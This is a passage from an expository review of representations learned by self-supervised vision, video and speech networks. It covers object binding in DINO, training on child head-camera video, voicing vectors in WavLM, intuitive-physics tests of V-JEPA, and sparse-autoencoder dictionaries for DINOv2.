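Another test picture contained two identical red cars, a red car of a different make and a red boat. The probe grouped patches by surface appearance in early layers, mostly separated the individual objects in middle layers, and grouped all the cars together in late layers. The patches' positions also became harder to read in the late layers. The researchers interpret this to mean that the network needs position to keep similar objects apart and discards it once the later layers encode kinds of object. The picture illustrates this interpretation, but a single example isn't enough to establish it.

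They also tested what the binding part does. At layer 18 of 24, they used the probe to extract $b$ from every patch and shuffled it among the patches of the picture, leaving the rest of each vector in place. They then retrained a simple readout for marking objects and measured its overlap with the true masks. In a second edit, they gave all patches of an object the average $b$ of that object:

| Measure | No edit | $b$ shuffled | $b$ averaged within each object |
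|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap for kinds of object | 44.1% | 39.2% | 43.6% |
| Overlap for individual objects | 35.1% | 28.2% | 37.0% |
| DINO loss | 0.618 | 0.675 | – |

The loss matters most because it measures the task the network was trained on. It rose when the binding part was scrambled, which suggests that this part helps with that task. But there was no control that shuffled a random part of equal size, so the rise cannot be attributed to binding. The averaging edit is more specific, since it improved results for individual objects but not for kinds. However, it used the true masks, which are essentially the answer, and gained less than two points. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

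### Why the objective matters

DINO is trained to match its outputs for different views of one image. Those views usually contain the same objects, so features that stay constant across an object can help match the views. MAE is trained to predict masked pixels, and nearby texture often predicts them well without information about where the object ends.

The accuracies are consistent with these explanations but do not test them, because the networks also differ in their training data. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) ran a more controlled comparison by retraining one architecture on ImageNet and changing parts of the DINO recipe. They measured how well each network matched points across pictures, for example finding the left ear of one dog given the left ear of another, and how well it classified whole pictures by a vote among their nearest neighbours.

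| Training | Points matched | Pictures classified |
|---|---|---|
| Two large crops of one image | 31.2% | 72.4% |
| The same, plus eight small crops | 32.0% | 79.1% |
| The same, plus small crops and hidden patches | 42.5% | 80.4% |
| Hidden patches only | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| One large crop, plus eight small crops | 10.6% | 47.0% |
| One crop in four altered colourings | 20.1% | 22.4% |
| Crops from two images of the same category | 7.3% | 31.0% |

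Training with two large crops of the same image nearly matches the result of the original recipe with small crops. Hiding patches adds ten points, but only in combination with the crops. Most surprisingly, pairing two different dogs (last row) almost eliminates the correspondence between ears in the patch code, even though it gives the network information about which pictures share a category, much as labels would. The code seems to need the same ear at different places, which two displaced crops of a single dog provide.

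The network trained with the hidden-patch objective alone classifies only 1.8% of pictures correctly, so it has learned almost nothing. MAE learns useful categories from a different masked objective, so this result should not count against masked training in general. Matching ears tests parts and categories rather than binding, so these experiments support the explanation for DINO's lead only indirectly. Sunagad and colleagues add that the balance between the components may shift with more data.

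### Binding fades with distance

An accuracy of 90.2% could suggest that DINOv2 represents whole objects. But part of that score may come from detecting that two patches are close together. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal therefore measured how the probability that the probe assigns to "same object" changes with the distance $d$ between two patches that do share an object:

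$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c .$$

The length $\lambda$ is the distance at which the part of binding that depends on distance falls to 37% of its initial value, and $c$ is the level that remains at large distances. For DINOv3 on COCO, another collection of photographs with object masks, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43, so the distance-dependent part falls to 7% after fifteen patches. The measured probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. On average, the probe therefore wrongly rates "different" as the likelier answer for those distant pairs.

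The decay appeared with three kinds of probe, and in DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP (for CLIP, $\lambda \approx 7.6$ and $c \approx 0.42$). Its size is less certain, since the drop from near to far pairs in DINOv3 ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the probe. MAE's signal was too weak to show any decay, with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

The code links patches of the same object least reliably when the object is large, because the patches can be farther apart. On ADE20K, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. Among pairs the same distance apart, object size made little difference.

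Singal concedes that some decay is expected because neighbouring patches look alike. The probe's confusion between objects of the same class is more informative. It correctly separated two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, 12 to 13 points less often than objects of different classes, such as a chair and a table. A classifier based only on the similarity of the vectors showed a gap of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. The probe's larger gap remained when Singal compared pairs at equal distances and objects of equal size. The probe's signal therefore has a component for the kind of object, beyond ordinary resemblance, which probably explains why binding levels off at $c$ instead of vanishing.

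When the same procedure matched objects by size, partly hidden objects bound no better than fully visible ones. Their advantage of 8 to 10 points before matching arose because they tended to be larger and more central. Parts also bind to their wholes. The probe linked a handle to its mug as readily as it linked two patches of the mug.

DINO's training produces a graded signal that links nearby patches of the same object, and a weaker signal that links patches of the same kind of object. This is a pre-symbolic representation of objecthood, and in the DINO networks it arises without labels or captions. It is not a code for each object as a unit. All the patches of a bed would share such a code, and two identical cars would have different ones, but the signal fades across the bed and the cars merge in the late layers. The code would also need to support a selective edit. Suppose the part of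 the representation that marks which object a patch belongs to were copied from one dog's patches to another's. If later layers then treated both dogs as one animal, without any change in how either looks, this would show that the network uses the code to distinguish individuals.

Still photographs may be a poor source for learning which parts of an image belong to the same object. Things that move together usually belong together, whatever their size or colour. In *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed masks from the motion in unlabelled videos and used them to train an image encoder contrastively. The encoder outperformed earlier networks at estimating depth and detecting objects in three dimensions. But the designers built in the principle that motion marks out objects, so the grouping did not emerge from a general objective.

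### Learning from a child's view

Video from a camera worn on a child's head is less tidy than ImageNet's pictures, which reflect human choices. For the SAYCam recordings, three children wore such cameras for an hour or two a week from about six months to two and a half years of age.

Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained networks on the images without the sound. Their best objective divided one child's video into episodes of 288 seconds and trained the network to predict which episode a frame came from. Hands, light and viewpoint change within seconds, while the room and its furniture often stay the same, so the task favours features that persist. Linear probes on the trained network identified categories such as "cat", "chair" and "car" well, sometimes better than probes on a network trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on the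 other two children's recordings also worked on the first child's frames, so what they learned was not limited to one home.

The study also looked for equivalents of the cat neuron. For each unit, the researchers compared the average response to its favourite category, $r_{\max}$, with the average response to all others, $r_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\text{rest}}}{r_{\max} + r_{\text{rest}}} .$$

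A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, one that responds three times as strongly to cats as to anything else scores 0.5, and one that responds equally to everything scores 0. Most units were not very selective, although a few responded strongly to car seats, computers or floors. The categories could be read from many units together, as in Smolensky's account of concepts. The region that supported the answer "cat" tended to extend beyond the cat, which suggests that the probe relied partly on the surroundings.

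Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, repeated the experiment with newer methods, including DINO. Across nine tasks, a network trained on 194 hours from one child reached on average 70% of the score of a network trained on all of ImageNet, compared with 19% for an untrained network. When Orhan and Lake averaged the vectors of each ImageNet category, the dog categories lay near one another, and birds, vehicles and clothing each formed separate groups. The network had received no labels, and this structure was weak or absent in the untrained network.

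The network's attention spread further into the background than the ImageNet network's did, and it was worse at recognising objects against new backgrounds. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had a similar weakness, so Orhan and Lake suspect that separating an object from its surroundings requires seeing objects against many different backgrounds. A second network, trained to complete half-hidden pictures, usually continued the colour and rough outline of an object but had trouble generating plausible legs for a dog.

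These results do not settle how children learn. The SAYCam recordings total roughly 40 days of waking life, so the results may understate what a child's experience can teach. They may also overstate it, because the child had already chosen where to look and the training used artificial crops and colour changes that no child sees. The order of experience may matter too. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) began training with grey, blurred video and gradually added colour and detail, to follow the development of an infant's sight. Their combined schedule gave better object recognition and depth perception than standard self-supervised training, including on infants' head-camera video.

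Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, looked for visual concepts that a child's parents had never named. The network they studied had learned to match one child's video frames with transcripts of what adults said to the child, so its training did involve text. They used CLIP to label each unit with the word that best fitted the pictures activating it. Some of these words, such as "rug", never occurred in the transcripts. To test the label "rug", for example, they showed the network four pictures and chose the one that most activated the unit with that label. For categories missing from the transcripts, this method chose the correct picture 76.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

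Words had shaped this network as a whole, so the result alone does not show that the concept of a rug can arise without language. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison network that learned from the same child's video with DINO, without any words, and scored 78.0% on the same kind of test. The speech seems to have added little to these visual categories.

Both scores depend on CLIP, which learned from captions, to match units to words. Ke and colleagues also assigned the labels partly using pictures from the test collection, which may raise the scores, and they found that some labels were spurious. A copy of the network with random weights still had units labelled with about 28% of the test categories, compared with slightly under half for the network trained on the child's video and the transcripts.

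## Speech sounds and physical events in audio and video networks

Much of the information in sound and video is in the order of events. The sound [b] differs from [p] mainly in when the voice starts, and a ball that rolls behind a screen should come out on the other side. Unlike a network for still images, a network that represents such things has to relate one moment to another.

### From sound waves to frame vectors

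A speech model typically receives a recording as 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. The first layers turn these into vectors called frames, one for every 320 measurements, so a second of speech becomes 50 frames, 20 milliseconds apart. Transformer layers then combine information across frames, so the vector for one moment also depends on the sounds around it. During training, the model predicts hidden stretches of the recording from the rest, without a transcript.

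A single speech sound, or *phone*, usually lasts several frames. To get one vector per phone, researchers average its frames or take the middle one. They find each phone using a transcript with timings, which the model never receives.

### Adding and scaling a voicing vector

English speakers make [b] and [p] with both lips, and [d] and [t] with the tip of the tongue behind the upper teeth. [b] and [d] are voiced, which means that the vocal folds vibrate, while [p] and [t] are voiceless. If voicing has a direction of its own, subtracting the vector for [t] from the vector for [d] should leave a voicing vector, and adding that to [p] should give [b]:

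$$r_{b} \approx r_{p} + (r_{d} - r_{t}) .$$

*[b] = [d]* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, February 2026) tested such analogies in three speech models trained only on English. The analogies covered 19 features, including voicing, nasality and lip rounding, in English and 95 other languages.

For each analogy, they computed the average cosine similarity between a [b] and other phones, between a [b] and the sum above, and between one [b] and another. The analogy succeeds if these three values rise in that order by more than the margin of error. The table shows the share of successful analogies in each model's best layer.

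| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| Cepstral coefficients | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are standard descriptions of a sound's frequencies, which a fixed formula computes without training. In the other languages, 68% of the analogies include a phone that English lacks, so WavLM's directions extend to sounds outside its training language. The study could not determine why the three models differ so much.

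The test is fairly easy to pass. [p] and [d] each resemble [b] more than a randomly chosen phone does, so the sum could pass even if the voicing step contributed little. Scaling the vector gives stronger evidence.

Choi and colleagues computed the voicing vector as the difference between the mean vectors of voiced and voiceless consonants. They added $\lambda$ times this vector to every frame of a phone in WavLM's last layer, with $\lambda$ between −5 and 5. A vocoder, a separate network trained to turn WavLM's vectors back into sound, then produced the audio.

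When a [b] was edited in this way, a larger $\lambda$ made the voice start earlier, and at high values voicing extended into the closure, while the lips were still shut. A negative $\lambda$ delayed the voice. In between, the acoustic measure of voicing changed smoothly, with no sudden switch from [p] to [b]. All eight features tested shifted the sound in the direction that phonetics predicts, although the effect levelled off for consonants that were already voiced. The rounding vector lowered the resonances of the vowel [i], as in "see", just as rounding the lips does, even though English has no rounded vowel of that kind (French does, as in *tu*).

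The edits show what the directions encode and that the encoding is graded. They don't show whether WavLM itself uses the directions to predict masked speech, because the vocoder produced the effects. Choi and colleagues also tested only one vocoder, so some of the behaviour may be specific to it.

### Finding where one sound ends

A voicing vector can also track a feature through a recording. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, published in July, projected each frame $r_t$ onto the vector $v_i$ of every feature:

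$$m_{t,i} \propto r_t^{\top} v_i - \alpha_i ,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the midpoint between the average projections with and without the feature. The result is a running chart of features. In the word "sun", voicing should rise as the vowel begins, and nasality should rise at the [n]. A boundary between phones is likely where the chart changes abruptly from one frame to the next, that is, where

$$\delta(t) = 1 - \cos(m_{t-1}, m_t)$$

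has a peak. The full method multiplies this signal by five others derived from the chart and one taken from the raw spectrum. Estimating the vectors takes less than a minute of transcribed speech.

The comparison systems were versions of WavLM retrained in full to find boundaries in TIMIT, a collection of English recordings. On new TIMIT recordings, the best of them scored 89.6 on a standard measure of boundary placement, and the feature chart scored 80.0. On seven other collections, with accented, impaired and non-English speech, the chart averaged 72.0 and the best retrained system averaged 69.2. The directions therefore carry timing information that transfers well to other collections, while retraining fits the network more closely to TIMIT.

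### A graded feature is not yet a symbol

WavLM's code has usable points between [p] and [b], and a step along the voicing direction corresponds to an actual change in the sound. Written letters, by contrast, are discrete and arbitrary. English has no word halfway between "bat" and "pat", so a writer has to choose "b" or "p". The shapes of those letters don't show how the sounds differ.

The parts of the code recombine, as symbols do. The same voicing step works on a sound made with the lips and on one made with the tongue. Voicing is a good example of a pre-symbolic representation because it can combine with other features, yet nothing found so far in the network forces a half-voiced sound to count as one phone or the other.

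Bharadwaj and colleagues' system makes that decision outside the network. It names a phone by comparing the chart with a table of features that linguists compiled and picking the closest match. The table supplies the discrete categories and lets the system name phones that were absent from its labelled data.

Some of the structure comes from the speakers, however. English speakers pronounce [b] and [p] differently because the difference distinguishes words, and a model trained only on English speech learns from that habit. Physical events in video depend less on human convention.

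### Prediction error on impossible videos

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by measuring how long infants look at different scenes. In a *violation-of-expectation* test, an infant watches two nearly identical scenes, one of which is physically impossible. In the impossible scene, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. If the infant looks longer at the impossible scene, psychologists interpret this as a sign of surprise.

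For a video network, prediction error replaces looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the test to V-JEPA, the video version of the JEPA design, which learns to predict the vectors of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. An encoder $f$ processes the frames so far, a predictor $p$ predicts the vectors of the next frames, and a second encoder $g$ computes the vectors of what actually follows:

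$$S_t = \lVert p(f(x_{\text{past}})) - g(x_{\text{future}}) \rVert_1 .$$

A video's surprise score is the average of $S_t$ over the video. The network is right about a pair if the impossible video has the higher score, so random guessing would be right half the time. V-JEPA needs no extra training for this.

| Benchmark | Videos | V-JEPA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Simulated, varied scenes | 98% |
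| GRASP | Simulated, simple scenes | 66% |
| InfLevel-lab | Filmed in a laboratory | 62% |

V-JEPA was the only model to score significantly above untrained networks on all three benchmarks. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models that had to pick out the impossible video. All the scores are best cases, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that worked best for each model and each physical property.

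Results differed widely between properties. On IntPhys, a smaller V-JEPA scored 84% to 86% on each of the three properties tested: objects do not vanish, do not jump from place to place, and keep their shape. Untrained networks scored 51% to 52%. On GRASP, the smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on whether unsupported objects fall off a platform, but showed no significant gain for collisions, objects passing through each other, or changes of colour. Garrido and colleagues suspect that collisions are too rare in the training videos, or too brief for the frame rate. On InfLevel-lab, V-JEPA failed on gravity and solidity, but those tests require remembering an earlier clip that is no longer in the network's input, so the failure is only weak evidence that it has not learned these properties.

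A network trained on just 128 hours of distinct video, repeated many times, scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. The researchers conclude that such expectations need no built-in knowledge of objects. The kind of video mattered, since a network trained only on short clips of hand movements and simple actions stayed near chance.

Sensitivity to violations of physics seems to depend more on predicting vectors than on how the target encoder learned them. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a target encoder to reconstruct pixels and then froze it. A second network that learned to predict the frozen encoder's vectors was also sensitive to these violations.

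A harder benchmark brought the scores down sharply. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, used realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which an object is hidden. They also tested Cosmos, which predicts the codes of a separately trained autoencoder:

| Model | Predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned vectors | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned vectors | 87.2% | 57.5% |
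| Cosmos | Autoencoder codes | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% |

V-JEPA's short memory may explain part of the drop, because it typically processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. Whatever the cause, the expectations it showed on the simple scenes did not carry over to realistic ones.

### Where physics becomes readable inside the network

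A surprise score depends on both the encoder and the predictor, so it does not show what the encoder alone represents. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of a large VideoMAE-v2. In the first third of the layers, linear probes could hardly distinguish possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. Accuracy in V-JEPA 2 then rose steeply to between 85% and 95%, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. Accuracy rose similarly in the large VideoMAE-v2, but not in smaller versions.

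To find out which motion variables become readable at that depth, they rendered videos of a single ball with known speed and direction. Probes recovered the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way up. Probes for detecting shuffled frames improved at the same depth. Probes for counting objects or classifying actions did not show this jump, so the jump seems specific to tasks that require following events through time.

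Joseph and colleagues looked for a single representation of each object's direction of motion that serves every task, like the one in a computer game's physics engine, but did not find it. The probe directions for motion and for plausibility were nearly perpendicular, with angles of 69° to 83°. This rules out a single linear code that serves both tasks, though the network could still compute plausibility from the direction of motion and store the result elsewhere.

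Direction and plausibility depended on the same layers. Suppressing attention between nearby patches and frames in those layers lowered $R^2$ for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 in the strongest case. In another setting, it lowered accuracy on plausibility from 78.3% to 51.9%. ImageNet accuracy never fell by more than 3.4 points, so the edit did not simply damage the network.

Motion direction was also hard to edit. Moving the representation along one probe direction left the decoded motion more than 80° from the target, while moving it along all of the several dozen probe directions found brought the error below 0.5°. A single concept direction therefore describes this variable poorly. These errors were measured with a probe, so it is still unknown whether V-JEPA 2's own predictions would follow the edit.

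### Why the type of probe matters

IntPhys 2 makes plausibility hard to read with a linear probe. In one of its scenes, a ball rolls along a path that may contain a brick, and the ball either rolls on or changes course. Each combination gives one video:

| | Ball rolls on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |
| Brick | Impossible | Possible |

A linear probe can only add a score for the brick to a score for the ball's path, so it fails here if a layer encodes the two separately, for the same reason it fails with the patches from a mug and a plate. It can succeed only if the network has already combined the two facts or if some unintended cue predicts the answer.

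In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared three probes. The linear probe and a small nonlinear network, or MLP, received one average over all patches and frames. The attentive probe received the whole sequence and could compare different moments. On IntPhys 2, a scene counted as correct only if both possible videos ranked above both impossible ones, which happens one time in six by chance. On the second benchmark, MVP, the answers for both videos in a similar-looking pair had to be correct.

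| Network | IntPhys 2: linear / MLP / attentive | MVP: linear / MLP / attentive |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48% / 46% / 65% | 48% / 88% / 95% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 39% / 54% / 66% | 48% / 86% / 94% |
| VideoMAE | 31% / 35% / 74% | 36% / 65% / 92% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51% / 48% / 59% | 36% / 66% / 90% |

Linear probes do worse on MVP mainly because they are linear, since an MLP using the same average recovers most of what the attentive probe finds in V-JEPA. On IntPhys 2, the MLP helps much less, so access to the sequence seems to matter. With that access, VideoMAE scores highest, although pixel-predicting networks did poorly when measured by prediction error. These networks evidently encode more about plausibility than their prediction errors indicate.

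The attentive probe may also be computing part of the answer itself. As a check, Punzo and colleagues retrained it on labels shuffled within each scene or pair, and its scores fell to about chance or below. But shuffled labels contain no rule that could carry over to new videos, so any probe would have failed. Training the same probe on the outputs of an untrained network would give a more informative baseline.

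Shuffling the frames of the test videos lowered the MLP probes' scores on MVP by 25 to 48 points, and replacing each video with one repeated frame lowered them by 58 to 87. Order clearly matters on MVP, although part of the drop from shuffling may occur because the probes were not trained on shuffled videos. On IntPhys 2, shuffling lowered the attentive probe's score by 27 points on V-JEPA but did not lower it on the newer V-JEPA 2.1. Some of the success on IntPhys 2 must therefore come from cues that do not depend on the order of events. The test set has only 51 scenes, so small differences between networks mean little.

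### Does prediction error measure physics?

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, November 2026) presents a test that separates impossible events from those that are only hard to predict. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the gap, and the reverse is true of falling further.

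V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both over the gap and on the platform. This looks like knowledge of physics over the gap, but on the platform it means that a ball passing through a solid surface produced less error than a ball landing on it. The error depended on the ball's path, not on what was underneath. A threshold for classifying videos as impossible, set on separate scenes, wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform.

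In videos of colliding and sliding objects, shifting all the colours throughout a clip also lowered the prediction error, and replacing the clip with a single repeated frame raised it. Yet a linear probe on V-JEPA 2 classified IntPhys 2 videos as possible or impossible with 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for simple pixel statistics. The network therefore contains a little information about plausibility that its prediction error does not reliably reflect. The platform test used only one family of simulated scenes, so it does not show how often the error is misleading in other scenes.

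In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) raise a related objection to V-JEPA's success on the earlier benchmarks. An object that jumps across the screen violates both the laws of physics and the ordinary statistics of motion. To separate the two, they flipped videos left to right, which keeps the physics intact, and also turned them upside down or played them backwards, which violates the physics when gravity or momentum is involved. All three changes preserve the low-level motion statistics. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose only for the upside-down and reversed videos, as it should. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA had scored 98%, its surprise rose for the left-right flip instead.

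Even a near-perfect score would not prove that a network represents physics. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) used four image encoders that had never been trained on video. Each encoder turns a video into a path through activation space, with one point per frame. The method measures how irregular each path is, for example how unevenly its direction changes, and picks the video with the more irregular path in each pair as the impossible one. Together, the encoders scored 93.3% on IntPhys 2, far above V-JEPA 2. Internò and colleagues call the link between irregular paths and impossible events purely statistical and do not claim that the encoders represent physics.

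### Training on a child's view

V-JEPA learned from internet videos, which differ greatly from what an infant sees. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA on all 472 hours of SAYCam, a set of head-camera recordings from three children that researchers have also used to train image networks. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance level. In the same evaluation, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%, and a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of internet tutorials scored 54%.

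Su and colleagues argue that more video, or more lifelike video, may not be enough, and that a network may also need data about its own movements and actions. A child who pushes a cup off a table learns what the push did, while a network trained on the recording receives only the images. They add that SAYCam covers a small part of what a child sees, so a larger collection might give better results.

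The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because IntPhys 2 is so hard that every network scored close to chance. These included Garrido and colleagues' network trained on 128 hours of tutorials, even though training on that amount of video gave scores above 70% on every property of the first IntPhys in their study. Testing the child-trained network on the first IntPhys, with Hu and colleagues' flipped videos as a control, would show more clearly whether a child's view teaches a network less about objects than internet video does.

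## Sparse autoencoders: finding concepts without labels

A probe can only find a concept that a researcher has labelled. Researchers could train probes to read the direction of a ball's motion from V-JEPA 2 because the people who rendered the videos knew that direction. If the network also had a code for patches that lie next to an animal, no probe would find it until someone labelled such patches. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, point out that this limit matters especially in vision, where the factors inside a network need not match the categories of ordinary language.

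A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector of the first network as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary at the same time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and name the entry if those inputs have something in common. Human categories therefore affect only the naming of the entries.

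### How the method works

A layer with 768 units can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each input contains only a few concepts, a network can assign each concept one of these directions and add up the directions of the concepts present with little interference. This idea, called *superposition*, would explain why a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the individual directions from these sums.

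Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $z$ with one number for each dictionary entry, and its decoder adds up the entries $d_j$ in those amounts:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$, the offsets $b$ and $c$, and the entries themselves, which usually have length one. The loss has two terms:

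$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j .$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most of the entries in $z$ end up at zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more entries than a simple one.

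Take a layer with two units, a dictionary of three entries and offsets of zero. A researcher has added the names after training. For the activation $x = (6, 4)$, the encoder computes:

| Entry | $d_j$ | Encoder weights | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 3 | 3 |
| Grass | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 5 | 5 |
| Teapot | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.75) | −3 | 0 |

The decoder returns $3 \times (1, 0) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 4)$, so the activation is three parts dog and five parts grass. Four parts dog, five parts grass and one part teapot also make (6, 4), because the extra dog and the teapot cancel, but the total activity is 10 instead of 8, so the penalty is higher. TopK with $k = 1$ would keep only the grass and reconstruct (3, 4), with a squared error of 9.

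### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 entries on the activations of 768 units in DINOv2, using 1.4 million ImageNet images. The autoencoder could use only eight entries for each image patch, but its reconstructions still explained more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

To see which entries a task draws on, they took linear readouts for classification, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to what) and depth estimation. A readout with weights $w$ computes $w^{\top}x$, which is approximately $\sum_j z_j\, w^{\top}d_j$. The importance of entry $j$ is therefore its average activity times its alignment with the readout:

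$$\text{importance}_j = \mathbb{E}[z_j]\; w^{\top} d_j .$$

Classification uses entries from all over the dictionary, while segmentation and depth estimation use fewer, which lie closer together.

For several ImageNet categories, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important entries fires on the patches around the animal but not on the animal. These "elsewhere" entries stop firing when the researchers mask the animal, so they do not simply detect background. Fel and colleagues interpret them as a learned negation, meaning that the picture contains a rabbit but this patch does not. A simpler explanation is also possible. Attention carries information about the rabbit to every patch, but an entry for "picture with a rabbit" may be left out on the rabbit's own patches, where entries for ears and fur compete for the eight places. In either case, a heat map of such an entry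 would wrongly suggest that the readout recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

The 50 most important entries for segmentation all fire along outlines, such as those of ears, towers or sea urchin spines. For depth, the researchers altered pictures to remove some cues and keep others, for example by blurring away shadows, and recorded how the important entries responded. One group responds to perspective, such as converging lines, another to shadows and gradual changes of light, and a third to abrupt changes in the fineness of detail. Some entries respond to a mixture of cues. DINOv2 learned to detect these cues without being given any information about depth.

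DINOv2 also computes four extra vectors per picture, called registers, which don't correspond to any patch. Hundreds of entries fire only on registers, in response to properties of the whole picture such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. A researcher working from a list of object names would probably not have looked for these properties.

Like any probe result, the importance scores do not show which entries DINOv2 itself uses.

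### Regions instead of directions

Entries in the DINOv2 dictionary cluster more than random vectors do, and some form opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. Three entries, which mark the left, right and bottom of the image, are active throughout the dataset. Under the usual form of the linear representation hypothesis for sparse autoencoders, the entries would instead be nearly perpendicular and each would be active only occasionally. Part of the clustering may come from the method, because an autoencoder lowers its loss by placing more entries where the activations vary most.

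Fel and colleagues propose that concepts are bounded regions instead. In their *Minkowski representation hypothesis*, each group of concepts has a few landmarks, called archetypes, and a patch vector is a sum of weighted averages:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1 .$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ of group $i$, and $S$ is the small set of groups that matter for the patch. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. Because the weights in a group sum to one, the group's contribution stays inside the convex region that its archetypes enclose, as in Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces. It can move towards "rabbit" only as far as the rabbit archetype, whereas movement along a direction has no limit. Pushing past the archetype produces a vector that has no meaning in the network,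 which could explain why interventions with a large $\gamma$ often stop working.

The architecture gives the idea some support. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to one, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads, as in the formula above. However, a head averages vectors computed from the current picture, which differ between pictures, while the hypothesis requires fixed archetypes. The proof also leaves out the nonlinear layers between attention steps.

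The measurements are suggestive at best, and Fel and colleagues call them preliminary:

- Straight lines between two patch vectors soon leave the neighbourhood of real data, while paths that hop between neighbouring vectors stay close to it. But such paths run through real vectors by construction. A sum of convex regions is also convex, so straight lines should stay inside it unless different patches use different groups.
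- Ten archetypes per picture reconstruct the patches with less error than the sparse autoencoder, although they must be averages of real patch vectors. The comparison favours the archetypes, which serve one picture at a time, while the dictionary has to serve all pictures.
- Archetypes fall into blocks that tend to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts for groups. Many other structures would also produce blocks.

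Even if the hypothesis is right, the activations of one layer are not enough to identify the groups. A regular hexagon, for example, is both the sum of two triangles and the sum of three line segments, so its shape alone does not determine which shapes were added. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and earlier layers to choose between possible groupings.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

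If a dictionary lists the concepts a network really has, training the autoencoder again should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the entries of two runs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On the language model Llama 3 8B, two runs with about 131,000 entries each shared only 30% of them. On a much smaller model, two runs with 32,000 entries each shared 42%. Even across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of a run's entries appeared in no other run.

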